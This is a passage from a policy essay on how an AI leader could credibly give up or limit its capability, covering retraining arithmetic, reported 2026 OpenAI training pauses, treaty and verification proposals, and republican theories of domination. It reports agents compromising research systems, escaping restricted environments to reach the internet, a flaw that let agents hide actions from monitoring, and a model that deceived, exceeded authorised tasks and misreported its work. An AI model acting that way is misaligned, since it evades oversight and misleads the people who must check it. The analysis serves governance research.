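AI models can now also do some of this work themselves, which has no nuclear counterpart. OpenAI reports that its agents, models that carry out tasks with computer tools, handle some troubleshooting that support staff used to do. But they are far from replacing the research team. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI found that its agents rarely did high-level planning. When they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight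 hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Still, a company that dismissed its engineers but kept its weights would retain some of their skill, and would not lose it as people retired.

The calculation that worked for Iran is harder to apply to AI. Partly enriched uranium left Iran with less work to do but did not make its centrifuges faster. A partly advanced AI model also leaves less work, and it can speed up that work by helping the researchers. If 300 days of research remain and the model makes the team 50% faster, the work takes 200 days. Nobody has a reliable figure for this speed-up, so any estimate of how long an AI developer would need to cross a dangerous threshold is less certain than the JCPOA's one-year figure was.

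### How long retraining would take

Suppose a company deletes a model that took 100 days to train, no copy survives, and the company later changes its mind. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, then:

*days to retrain = days the original run took ÷ share of chips kept ÷ gain in efficiency*

If the leader kept all its chips and methods, it needs 100 days to replace the deleted weights. If it kept only a tenth of the chips, it needs 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Although deleting weights is the more dramatic gesture, surrendering chips therefore delays a return much more.

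Better methods shorten the delay. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The last column of the table uses these figures to show how long methods would take to improve by each amount.

| Chips kept | Efficiency of methods | Days to retrain | Months until methods are this good |
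|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unchanged | 100 | 0 |
| A tenth | Unchanged | 1,000 | 0 |
| A tenth | 3 times | About 333 | About 13 (8–22) |
| A tenth | 6 times | About 167 | About 21 (13–36) |
| A tenth | 10 times | 100 | About 27 (17–47) |

On the central estimate, a little over two years of progress makes up for the loss of nine-tenths of the chips. If the company started at once with the old methods, the run would take 1,000 days. Waiting a year for better methods would shorten the run to about 350 days, so it would finish roughly 720 days after the decision to return, nine months sooner.

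These figures depend on progress continuing somewhere. If every developer stopped research, the 1,000 days would stay at 1,000. Specialists also disagree about the rate. The data used by Ho and colleagues end in 2023. Some of the same researchers later found faster progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), though they considered the two results broadly consistent. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), argue that most of the measured gains appear only at large scale, so progress for small models has been much slower. If they are right, a company retraining a small model would gain less from waiting than the table implies.

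The formula also leaves out work before and after the main run. The company would have to prepare data, test its software and check the result, and a run can fail. But it would know that its original approach had worked, so it could skip many of the experiments that led to it. The Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment thought they had the same advantage over wartime Los Alamos.

A company that retrains a deleted model does not regain its full lead if its rival has kept working. Suppose the company was 180 days ahead when it deleted the weights, and its rival continues at the same pace. If the company starts retraining immediately with all its chips, it has its old model back while the rival still needs another 80 days to match it. If it uses only a tenth of its chips, the rival passes it after 180 days. Waiting for better methods does not help, because they take 13 months to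 become three times as efficient, which is longer than the lead. Although better methods make a lost capability easier to recover over time, the lead becomes harder to recover, at least while rivals keep working.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training in 2026 for safety reasons. It never offered to give up its position, but the pauses provide some evidence of how quickly a developer can restart when it has kept everything.

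The first pause came after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

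OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during the pause and later stressed that it had not halted all research. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, 39 days after the July shutdown, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would soon release the model concerned, Astra.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and this time it also stopped running them internally. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training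 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI spent those days making its systems safer rather than rebuilding anything it had lost. It still had the weights, chips and staff, so its reconstitution time, the time between deciding to resume and regaining the capability it had given up, was probably close to zero. As with North Korea's idle reactor, the length of a pause is weak evidence of how long a return would take.

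Monitoring, a lasting safeguard, may delay OpenAI more than either pause did. The company now checks its most capable models for dangerous behaviour as they work, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. If the extra computation comes from a fixed stock of chips, monitored work that used to take 100 days takes 120. The figure varies a great deal between tasks, and OpenAI can stop monitoring at any time, but over a year the delay could exceed the 11 days lost in September.

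Outsiders had little means of following any of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the October restart on the 23rd, 22 days after it happened. Anyone who relied on the company's public statements could have believed for three weeks, twice the length of the pause, that the pause was still in force. OpenAI had at least told the US government in August that it planned to delay Astra.

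Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, got access to OpenAI's internal systems for a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. Inspectors checking a surrender of AI capability would need much more access than this, and would need to keep it.

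Nobody outside OpenAI could stop it from resuming. Axios notes that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but weakened that commitment in February 2026.

### A model shelved but not destroyed

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

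OpenAI gave up a product launch, at a real commercial cost, but it did not abandon the work behind the model. It plans to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A base model is the result of the first and usually largest stage of training, before developers shape how the model behaves. Like the pit of a dismantled warhead, it is a costly component that remains ready for use in another design. A state that keeps its pits in storage has reached only the first level on the VERTIC scale.

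Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the same newspaper, reports that the company also expects its later models to be more capable than the one it shelved. The decision therefore delayed public access to a capability that OpenAI had already reached and intended to surpass. Customers and rivals could no longer test the company's newest model, so they had to judge the size of its lead from what OpenAI and the press reported.

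## Proposals for binding an actor with an AI lead

OpenAI's pauses lasted only as long as OpenAI wanted them to. Other governments would need a more binding commitment from an actor whose lead might let it overpower them. Some proposals would let the leader keep its capability and try to prevent abuse, while others would limit the capability.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, take the first approach. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which the paper calls "trampling". They mean AI that outperforms people at most mental work and gives its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible. But a rival that feared the United States would gain one might attack first, so reassuring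 the rival would serve American interests too.

Companies are building this AI, but Patell and Guest focus on the US government because it could buy or take over the capability, and because rivals may assume the companies already work for it.

### Future power and changing intentions

A promise of restraint faces two obstacles. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The other is the type shift problem, in which intentions change. A sincere government may lose an election, or find dominance more attractive once it is within reach.

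They model this as a game. The rival can attack now, at a cost of *c*, or wait and risk a much larger loss, *V*, if the leader later turns on it. If the chance of that is *p*, the rival waits only if:

*p ≤ c ÷ V*

If the rival would lose 12 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will accept up to a 12% risk of being trampled rather than go to war. This part of the model assumes a leader that turns aggressive will strike. A large enough penalty would restrain even an aggressive leader, and its turn to aggression would then not matter.

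The rival's uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to trample others. The overall risk is 15%, so the rival attacks. If American measures reduce the last figure to 40%, the risk falls to 10% and the rival waits. These hypothetical numbers illustrate why Patell and Guest think that modest measures could work in realistic conditions, even though they would fail against a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample others. The measures may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

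### Signals that cost something

Any government can say that it means no harm. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, actions that a government would be less willing to take if it were lying. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | The gain may outweigh the damage to its reputation |
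| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow agreed rules | An aggressive leader pays too, then waits |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | An aggressive leader pays too, then waits |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets deposited with a third party | The gain may outweigh the deposit |

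Sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive leader has more reason than a sincere one to avoid an early war. Both want to avoid the damage of war, but the aggressive leader also wants to survive until it can dominate everyone else. So it will accept any cost that a sincere leader would accept. Once it has its advantage, it bears the same cost whether or not it keeps its promise, so the cost no longer affects its decision.

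Tying hands at least penalizes betrayal, but the penalty may be small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters less to a country that no longer needs their cooperation.

Congress could discourage a first strike by insisting on being consulted beforehand, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

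Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, reducing the secrecy around AI-derived weapons, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They expect each measure to be weak alone but think several together might be enough. Some could backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to expect such weapons.

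### Making abuse impossible

A foreclosure guarantee is an action taken now that would make a later abuse of AI power impossible or extremely difficult, not merely costly. If it worked, it would overcome both obstacles, because neither greater power nor a new government could bring the option back. Ukraine came close to this when it gave its inherited warheads to Russia, since it could not recover or replace them.

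An AI leader could try to build systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even on the government's orders. Developers can't do either with confidence today. Users regularly get models to do things they were trained to refuse, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals.

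Verification is also difficult. A rival would have to confirm that every known system had the guarantee and that no secret systems existed. Checking the known systems might require seeing technical details that would help the rival build its own, and ruling out secret ones might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States.

Even a reliable guarantee might leave a loophole. A model that refused to design weapons could still help to invent a material or sensor that human engineers then used in weapons. The developer could block all research with possible military uses, but would lose much useful science.

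The guarantee would also have to carry over to later models. AI systems already help to build their successors, so each one would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and risky if it succeeded. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this mechanism would deliberately make correction harder. It could also entrench bad principles as firmly as good ones.

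Special hardware might enforce some limits on what models can do, but its designers think it could take several years to develop. Foreclosure guarantees are still a research aim, and no government could offer one now.

### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three more drastic mechanisms, which they call speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of them today and far from obvious that it should.

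The simplest proposal is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the deposit is worth at least as much as the gain from breaking it. A deposit of 100 deters a leader that would gain 80, but if AI later raises the gain to 800, the leader can forfeit the deposit and still be 700 better off. The deposit would therefore have to grow at least as fast as the gain. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

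A powerful leader might also take its deposit back by force. If it has an even chance of succeeding, the expected loss on a deposit of 100 falls to 50, which is less than even the gain of 80, so the deposit no longer deters it. The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time.

The parties also need to decide when the leader gets its deposit back. If they fix a date, an aggressive leader can wait for it. Using AI chips as the deposit may solve this problem. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it likes, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Because chips go out of date within several years, the United States would have to keep sending new ones, and a halt in deliveries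 would give some warning. But the United States would also have to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause. Still, this arrangement would give rivals a safeguard that Ukraine lacked under the Budapest Memorandum, since Russia had deposited nothing that it would lose by taking Crimea.

Active shields, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to inspect them, make sure nobody removed the restrictions, and check that the shields made up a large part of the arsenal. The weapon would also have to recognise an attack, even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself over a particular country is a simpler version, because it only has to determine its location.

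The locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, because they restrain individuals but not the government that holds the codes.

Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by disabling the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" in the Iran deal, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, so a penalty of this kind can take effect even when powerful states object. But much stronger governments imposed that penalty on Iran, whereas an actor with an AI lead would have to set one up against itself and leave it in place after becoming strong enough to remove it. A way to cancel the penalty would protect against false alarms, but it would also give the actor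 a way to escape.

### The MIRI treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a treaty that does not depend on the AI leader's good intentions. It aims to stop anyone from building superhuman AI until researchers know how to control it, which the group thinks could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

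The treaty's main limit is on the total computation used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would start at about a fifth of the estimated computation used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so companies have already passed it, but they could keep using the models they have.

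Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, a rough figure that ignores interruptions, the limits fit together like this:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About a week | About two years |
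| 1,000 | About three hours | About 12 days |
| 10,000 | About 17 minutes | About 28 hours |

A group with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach the banned level of training compute, but one that had hidden 1,000 chips could reach it in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore want to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

They also want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. As training methods improved, a fixed limit on computation would allow more capable models every year, and home computers could eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of normal progress. Under the treaty, developers could use only approved methods in monitored runs, so an unfamiliar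 method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty would have serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, and governments would gain powers over researchers and data centres that they could abuse. But they argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superhuman AI. Readers who think that such AI is far off, or that developers can control it, will find this argument less persuasive.

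Their plan also leaves most of the chips running, so a country that left the treaty could start a large training run at once. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, resuming such training might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on detection and enforcement to deal with violations. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could extend to disrupting a country's AI projects. Because it leaves the equipment in place and relies on enforcement, the treaty resembles the Iran deal more than Libya's surrender of its equipment.

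### A breakout time of two to three years

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, takes the Iran deal as its model. It would base limits on how long a well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, rather than fix a limit on computation. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The proposal calls for this breakout time to be at least two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that a target of three years might turn out to be one year in practice.

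The author thinks self-improving AI is only one to two years away, so a freeze at today's level would not be enough. The proposal is therefore to delete the weights of at least the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. Companies could still start from the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. A developer 18 months from the danger level might then be about 25 months away. To extend that to 36 months, a pause would also have to slow the developer's work by about 30%, mainly by limiting chips. Inspectors could check the chip limits far more easily than the deletions.

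The authority in charge could adjust the limits. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it could order companies to delete another model or hold fewer chips. This addresses a weakness of fixed thresholds. But companies and governments would be agreeing in advance to destroy valuable property whenever the authority's estimate changed, and they would probably fight over every estimate.

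The estimates are the weakest part of the plan. Nobody knows how much research separates current models from dangerous ones, or how much the models themselves would speed up that research. The proposal is right that having enough time to respond is what matters, but no inspector could measure that time as the IAEA measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

### What inspectors could detect now

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) look for the point at which enforcement fails. They hold that any group of chips large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. As training becomes more efficient, smaller groups can violate the agreement, until inspectors can no longer find them all. A post announcing the paper, *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, puts this point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody actively hides the chips.

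On that estimate, governments could probably enforce a pause today if a dangerous training run needed, say, 90,000 chips. If efficiency tripled each year, the same run would need 30,000 chips after one year and 10,000 after two, so the pause would reach the limit of what governments could enforce in two years unless they also slowed research. It would reach that limit sooner if a state concealed its chips, as a state breaking the agreement presumably would.

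Finding hidden chips is also the least developed part of existing plans. Koopmanschap and Barten find that these plans focus more on controlling known chips than on detecting chips elsewhere or stopping people from acquiring them. The IAEA had the same trouble with secret nuclear sites.

Inspectors could do more at known sites, but mostly in person. According to Scher and colleagues, they would at first need continuous physical access to tell whether chips were training new models or running old ones. Remote checks are still at an early stage, and the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install the software they require.

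Some critics think the nuclear comparison fails at this point. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* accepts arms control as a model for declared thresholds and crisis channels, but not for enforcement. It raises the question of whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was complying. With current technology and access to the sites, Washington could probably confirm that China's largest known data centres were complying, but not that China had no others.

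### Promises that companies can withdraw

Companies and governments have so far offered much weaker commitments than any of these. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But the new policy makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, and Anthropic needed no one else's consent to adopt it.

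In Patell and Guest's terms, the original promise was a case of tying hands, and the only penalty for breaking it was damage to Anthropic's reputation. That penalty did not stop Anthropic from dropping the promise, even though doing so offered nothing like a decisive strategic advantage.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors may make it harder for a company to change course unnoticed. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that left would face no fixed penalty.

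### The talks between the United States and China

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington that September. Trump played down the prospect of an agreement, saying that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

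The summit nevertheless produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a plan for a channel through which the two governments would report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage mentions limits on training, chips or research.

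Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would start with transparency measures and add the limits later, so such an exchange could be an early step towards a treaty, but it could equally be all that either government wants.

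Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Outsiders therefore do not know which decisions it covers, and neither country has published a way to check that the other is keeping it.

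## Whether power that could be regained is still power over others

Most of these proposals would leave an AI leader with its capability or able to regain it. Even if it kept every promise, its rivals might be safe only because it chose to leave them alone. In republican political theory, which goes back to ancient Rome, that kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom.

### Power that nobody uses

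The Romans contrasted the slave, who depended on a master's will, with the free person, who did not. A slave with an easy-going master might do as he liked all day, but only with the master's permission. Modern republicans use the word domination for being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the idea, gives the example in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. If the employer lets the worker speak, the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the employer still decides whether the worker may speak.

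For Pettit, interference means removing one of a person's options, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference is not domination if the person subject to it controls it. Someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, with instructions not to return it until 24 hours after being asked, is not dominated when the friend follows those instructions.

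Republicans do not demand perfect protection either. Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He is writing about individuals, and assumes that the domination of a group can matter only because of its effect on the members. The idea extends easily to countries, whose citizens would suffer if a stronger power turned on them.

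### What counts as holding power

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that the power to interfere must be "more or less ready to be exercised" before it counts as domination, which excludes a power that someone has still to develop (quoted in Gädeke 2020, *Does a Mugger Dominate?*). By this condition, a mugger who has left his gun at home does not dominate the people in the park, though he might do so tomorrow. A visitor who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag does not dominate them either, because Pettit thinks people have a power only if they are aware of it.

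The readiness condition is easy to apply to someone who is holding a gun or has left it at home, but harder to apply to someone who gave up a power and could rebuild it. It therefore helps to separate three positions.

| Position | What stands in the way of using the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ready power | The holder's own decision | A state with assembled weapons |
| Recoverable power | The holder's decision, then time and work | A developer that deleted its weights but kept its chips |
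| Blockable power | The same, plus other people able to stop the work | Japan and South Africa |

Japan and South Africa have only power that others could block. Both have enough fissile material for a weapon, but each would probably need months or years to build one. Inspectors know where the material is, and other governments could apply pressure or use force before a weapon was ready. South Africa once had an arsenal and Japan never did, but this matters only if it changes what each could do now, and South Africa may well be further from a usable weapon than Japan.

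The AI developer is in a different position. Suppose it deleted a model powerful enough to let it overpower others, but kept all its chips and could train the model again in 100 days. If no inspector is watching its data centres and nobody has the authority to stop the training run, it can regain that power just by deciding to retrain. If it secretly kept a copy of the weights, it still has that power without retraining, and outsiders could not tell whether it had kept a copy.

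Retraining would not restore the developer's power over a rival that had caught up in the meantime, but people without such a model would still be exposed.

On a literal reading of Pettit's condition, an agent who could regain power does not dominate anyone, because that power is not yet fully developed. His 2026 paper suggests the same conclusion, since it treats the chance that an existing agent will gain the resources to dominate as only a possibility of domination.

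But the mugger example suggests a different answer if his gun is in a hut five minutes away, the park gates are locked and nobody can call for help. The visitors then have almost as much reason to humour him as if he were carrying it. Similarly, the developer could warn a government today that it will punish defiance in 100 days. If the government can do nothing to prevent the punishment in the meantime, the warning is a credible threat, which Pettit counts as interference.

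Whether power is "more or less ready" should therefore depend on whether others can block it, as well as on how long it takes to regain. If the holder can regain it whatever anyone else does, the people exposed to it already depend on the holder's goodwill. If they can use the delay to build a defence or stop the holder from regaining it, the power is blockable. This reading stretches Pettit's wording, but it fits his reason for caring about unused power.

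Gädeke's own theory partly supports this reading. She argues that domination needs a lasting power that laws or social norms sustain, such as the power the law once gave husbands over their wives. A mugger who seizes an opportunity does not have such power. An AI developer is more like the husband than the mugger if its legal rights protect its chips and no rule prevents it from retraining.

A foreclosure guarantee, if anyone could build one, would take the developer out of all three positions.

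### Whether everyone dominates everyone

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit is answering, objects to counting unused power as domination. He points out that almost any group of people could interfere with almost anyone if they joined forces. Your neighbours, for example, could lock you in your house. If the mere possibility of interference dominates you, then every such group dominates you, and no police force can help, because the police could join in too. Freedom from domination may then be an ideal that nobody could achieve, which would make it useless for deciding what to do. Thomas Simpson had made a similar argument in 2017.

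Pettit replies that Kolodny fails to distinguish an existing agent's power to interfere with you from the possibility that an agent with such a power will come to exist. Pettit counts only the existing power as domination. Your neighbours are not a single agent merely because they could become one, even if each would gladly join in.

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett accept that an informal group can dominate someone. In their example, a person walks into a café full of hostile racists. The group has power over the newcomer if each customer knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave. If none of them knows this, the group does not yet have that power.

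Kolodny answers that people may well discover what they could do together. Pettit agrees, but says this shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. Pettit's reply works well for neighbours, who rarely think about forming a gang, but the awareness condition is much less reassuring about governments and AI companies, which employ people to find out what they could do.

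Recoverable power can count as domination without bringing back Kolodny's problem, because a developer that could restart its training differs from an ambitious student who could one day become a dictator. The student would need thousands of people to cooperate, and many others could refuse. The developer already has its staff and chips, knows that its method works, and can itself order the training to restart. It still needs its engineers to obey, so a company whose staff would refuse has less power than its stock of chips suggests.

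### Whether probability is what matters

Other critics think republicans are really worried about risk. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Gädeke quotes, says that "it is the prospect of interference, not the mere potential, that is important". On his view, a capacity to interfere matters because it helps us estimate how likely interference is. Gädeke finds similar points in the work of Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of interference.

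The two views can disagree even when the risk of attack is the same. Suppose one state has a ready weapon and a 2% chance of deciding to use it against its neighbour this year. Another has dismantled its weapons and has a 10% chance of trying to rebuild and use them, but other countries would stop four attempts out of five, so its neighbour also faces a 2% risk. If only probability matters, the two neighbours are equally free. On the republican view of freedom, the neighbour of the armed state is worse off, because its safety depends entirely on that state's decision.

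Pettit accepts that a threat deserves more worry the likelier it is. But he thinks a person under someone else's power has a separate complaint, which remains however unlikely interference is. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (Bryan, 2021) discusses a practical rule that Pettit drew from this in earlier work. Republicans should try to remove even the possibility that someone will abuse a power that already exists, but should weigh powers that might emerge later by their likelihood. How the rule applies to recoverable power therefore depends on whether that power already exists. If it does, it is not enough to reduce to 2% the risk that the developer retrains its model.

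Carter and Kramer can explain much of the complaint without giving up their own view. A slave who must flatter his master to avoid a beating has already lost the combined option of speaking his mind and staying safe. According to *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, a conference paper on the dispute, Carter thinks republicans should accuse some liberals of misunderstanding the liberal idea of freedom instead of blaming the idea itself. If a country makes trade concessions to stay on good terms with an AI leader, both sides can agree that the country has lost some freedom.

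They still disagree about a power that nobody is likely to use and nobody adapts to. Gerald Gaus, another critic, imagined a former Soviet general who kept some working nuclear missiles in Ukraine during the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus accepts that the general would have made him slightly less secure, but he finds it absurd to say that the general made him freer by giving up the missiles, since Gaus had never heard of the man.

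Lovett answers that domination requires a social relationship, in which people take account of each other when they decide what to do. The general has no such relationship with Gaus and so does not dominate him. Bryan rejects this answer and accepts the conclusion that Gaus finds absurd, that the general does dominate him. Bryan argues that people who learned about the general would have reason to change their plans, and that not knowing about him does not reduce his power over them. Bryan treats such cases as a test of institutions. The general could threaten people only because nobody was tracking old weapons or enforcing the law against him, and governments can correct both failures.

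Pettit's recent paper fits Bryan's answer better than Lovett's, because on its account someone who finds out later about another's power was unfree all along. Secret AI projects also count against Lovett's condition. If a developer publicly deleted a dangerous model but hid a copy, the condition would imply that the developer dominated nobody until someone became suspicious. The people it had deceived would reasonably say they had been at its mercy from the start.

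Probability is still the better guide to some decisions. A government choosing whether to spend money on chip inspections or missile defence needs to know which would prevent more harm, and it cannot work that out from the fact that both threats are forms of domination. The republican view adds a reason to object to unchecked power even when its holder seems trustworthy.

### Whether blocking a return is enough

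Blockable power avoids domination only if other people really can stop the return in time. They need:

*rebuilding time > detection delay + response time*

Suppose governments monitor the developer that needs 100 days to retrain its model. Inspectors would notice a forbidden run after 30 days, and governments would need another 50 to agree on a response and shut the data centre down, which would leave 20 days to spare. If training methods then became three times as efficient, which might take about 13 months, the run would take 33 days. Inspectors would still notice it on day 30, but governments would have only three days to act. The developer's power would have changed from blockable to recoverable, even though it had bought no more chips and broken no rules.

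Those who could stop a state from rearming must also be willing to do so. If they are free not to, anyone exposed to that state's power depends on their goodwill as well as the state's. Ukraine was in a similar position after 1994, when the Budapest Memorandum required Britain and the United States only to consult if Russia broke its promises. Republican theorists want people to have protection as a right, so governments would need a duty to intervene and would have to face some penalty if they failed to.

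Having the power to stop others can itself be a form of domination. Pettit describes lifeguards whom a local council hires to watch a beach and who have a plan for each kind of emergency. They count as a collective agent because they share a goal and each can rely on the others to do their part. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the swimmers. A group of governments with an agreed plan for shutting down data centres would be a collective agent in the same sense. It would be an actual group with an actual power, so Pettit's reply to Kolodny would not excuse it.

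Who controlled the group would determine whether it dominated developers or the people who rely on them. Inspectors who could stop only training runs above a published limit, and had to justify each decision to an independent court, would have narrow, controlled power. Governments that could bomb any data centre they considered suspicious would have power much closer to the kind they were trying to prevent. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran show how blocking can work when the blockers choose the target and the time. Iranians cannot control such decisions, even if the attacks stop their government from getting a bomb.

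Bryan points out that the more firmly institutions entrench protection against domination, the less freedom citizens may have to change course democratically. For example, voters in a country that had signed a permanent limit on training might later decide that better medical research was worth the risk, but be unable to get it.

Blocking therefore gives the blockers some power, but this can be less than the power they take away. The authority to switch off a training run is much less power than the ability to overpower a country, as long as the blockers do not keep advanced models for themselves. If they do, someone has to be able to block them too. The United States and China might be able to block each other under a treaty, since each would have inspectors in the other's data centres and the strength to respond to a violation. A smaller country such as Kenya could do little to stop either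 of them, and nothing if the two agreed to break the limits together.
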